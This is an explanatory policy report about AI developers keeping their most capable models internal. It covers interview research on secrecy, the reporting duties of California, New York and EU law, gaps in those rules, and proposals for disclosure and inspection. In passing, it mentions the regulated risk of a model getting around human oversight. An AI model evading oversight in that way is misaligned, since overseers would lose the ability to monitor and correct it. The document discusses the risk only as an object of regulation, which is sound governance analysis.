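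An OpenAI spokesperson replied that the company had adopted new safety requirements that could slow its releases. Anthropic's spokesperson said that "keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe" and that the company might slow down or hold back even if doing so hurt its own interests. Anthropic had already delayed training one recent model to improve security.

The sources were anonymous, and worried people have more reason to talk to a journalist, so the report can't show how common these views are. But the companies didn't dispute in either reply that they have much stronger models than they sell. Outsiders can be fairly confident that these models exist, but they know little about what the models can do outside the areas the companies advertise.

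For *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (2026), Field, Douglas and Krueger interviewed 25 people from AI companies, universities and other organisations in August and September 2025. They asked what companies would do with models that could contribute meaningfully to AI research. Of the 20 who gave a clear answer, ten expected companies to keep such models internal, four expected public deployment, and six thought it would depend on the company or the circumstances. Seventeen of the 25 expected companies or governments to increasingly reserve models with advanced coding or research abilities for themselves.

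The most common argument for secrecy, raised in 12 interviews, was that releasing such a model would help competitors. Participants in ten interviews mentioned limited computing power, since a company can't use the same chips to serve customers and do its own research at the same time. One participant suggested that $100,000 of computing might do research worth $1 million in salaries. In favor of release, participants in ten interviews pointed out that companies need revenue and have to impress investors.

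A researcher at one of the leading companies made an argument much like von Hippel's, that AI companies know far less about every other field than about AI and so have a strong incentive to let people in those fields use their models.

The interviews are better evidence of participants' reasons than of how many held each view. Field and colleagues invited 182 people, but only 25 took part, ten of whom were found through referrals and professional contacts. They also used Claude to sort the answers into categories. If three of the ten participants who expected secrecy had answered differently, the share would have fallen from half to about a third.

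Mills describes a proposal for companies to keep their strongest models internal but let outsiders benefit through products for business, science or mathematics. Customers would get some of the value, but mostly through uses the companies had already thought of.

### What the law requires

Developers have some legal duties to report on internal models, mainly under California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act, and the European Union's AI Act with its code of practice for general-purpose AI. Kwon and Casper describe these rules as they stood in January 2026.

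| | California | New York | European Union |
|---|---|---|---|
| Regular information for regulators about internal use | Confidential summaries of risk assessments every quarter | The same | Mainly a high-level description of how the company manages risk |
| Deadline for reporting serious incidents | 15 days, or 24 hours if there is an imminent danger to life | 72 hours, or 24 hours if there is an imminent danger to life | 2 to 15 days, depending on severity |
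| When a more detailed report on a model is due | When the developer makes it available to others | The same | When the developer places it on the market |

Both American laws also require large developers to publish a framework for managing catastrophic risks from internal use, including the risk that a model gets around human oversight. Developers must review their risk assessments before using a model extensively inside the company. California protects employees who report dangers. New York requires developers to register, so regulators know which companies to watch but not which models those companies have.

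Kwon and Casper identify three gaps in these rules, one of which is their unclear scope. Neither American law defines "extensively", for example, so a company could describe months of heavy use as research. In Europe, the Act probably covers most models that companies use internally for practical work, but nobody has tested this.

Another gap is that the rules suit products released in distinct versions, but a company can change an internal model every day. Suppose the company assesses a model in January, then spends February training it further and connecting it to more tools. By March the model may be much more capable, but if the company judges each change too small to matter, it doesn't have to report anything until the next quarterly summary.

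Regulators often know too little about unreleased models to know what to ask. A proposed federal law would let the American government demand a model's code, training data and weights. But officials would first have to know the model existed, and one used only inside the company might leave no public sign. When companies report to California or New York, they send summaries rather than test data, and neither state's law provides for independent checks.

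The American government may learn more through informal channels. Constantin cites Axios, which describes the NSA's oversight of unreleased models as "a secret regulatory regime" under which the administration has rejected or pulled back several. This could give the government a much better view of the models than any of the published laws does, but outsiders couldn't check which models it stopped or why.

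These rules also cover only catastrophic risks and serious incidents, which are a small part of what there is to discover. A developer could comply fully without mentioning that an internal model was very good at designing batteries.

### Whether disclosure would help rivals

Charnock and colleagues propose that developers disclose much more about internal models, covering their capabilities, uses, safeguards and governance. Their proposal also applies to released models if staff use them for important internal work, such as AI research. Developers would report every 90 days, or sooner after a significant change, with a general account for the public and details for regulators or trusted evaluators. Charnock and colleagues would start with four questions:

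- Which worrying behaviours does the company monitor, and how does it plan to respond?
- How do its internal models' abilities differ from those of its public ones?
- What safeguards does it use for them?
- How much of the work on its training systems does a human expert review, and how?

One objection to these reports is that they would help competitors. Charnock and colleagues accept that a developer could reveal a new use for AI, or a major training run, long before it planned to. If it reported moving much of its computing power to internal research, rivals might feel they had to do the same. Charnock and colleagues suggest that developers publish only general summaries, delay sensitive information, or give it to regulators and evaluators in confidence.

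Publishing only a general summary offers little protection when the main secret is that something is possible. Publicity about GPT-3 seems to have sped up the development of rival models, even though OpenAI didn't release the weights. Similarly, competitors would learn what to aim for from a one-sentence report that an internal model could prove major theorems. Delaying publication and sharing the report confidentially with regulators would work better, since regulators can then act on it while it is kept from competitors.

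The objection is much weaker for the other three questions. Knowing that a company has a human expert review 40% of changes to its training systems would hardly help a competitor build a stronger model. Companies already publicise many of their internal models' abilities. Anthropic, for example, reported that Mythos Preview had made its staff about four times as productive on average. Required reports would therefore mostly add information that companies are less keen to advertise, such as failed safeguards.

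Making sure the reports are true would be harder. Charnock and colleagues think developers have little incentive to mislead, because false statements would stay on record and could later embarrass them. That seems optimistic if nobody outside the company can examine the models. A company might also avoid looking closely at its own practices so that it had less to report. Regular inspections like METR's would deal with both problems better than a longer questionnaire, and inspectors could check sensitive claims without publishing anything that would help a rival.
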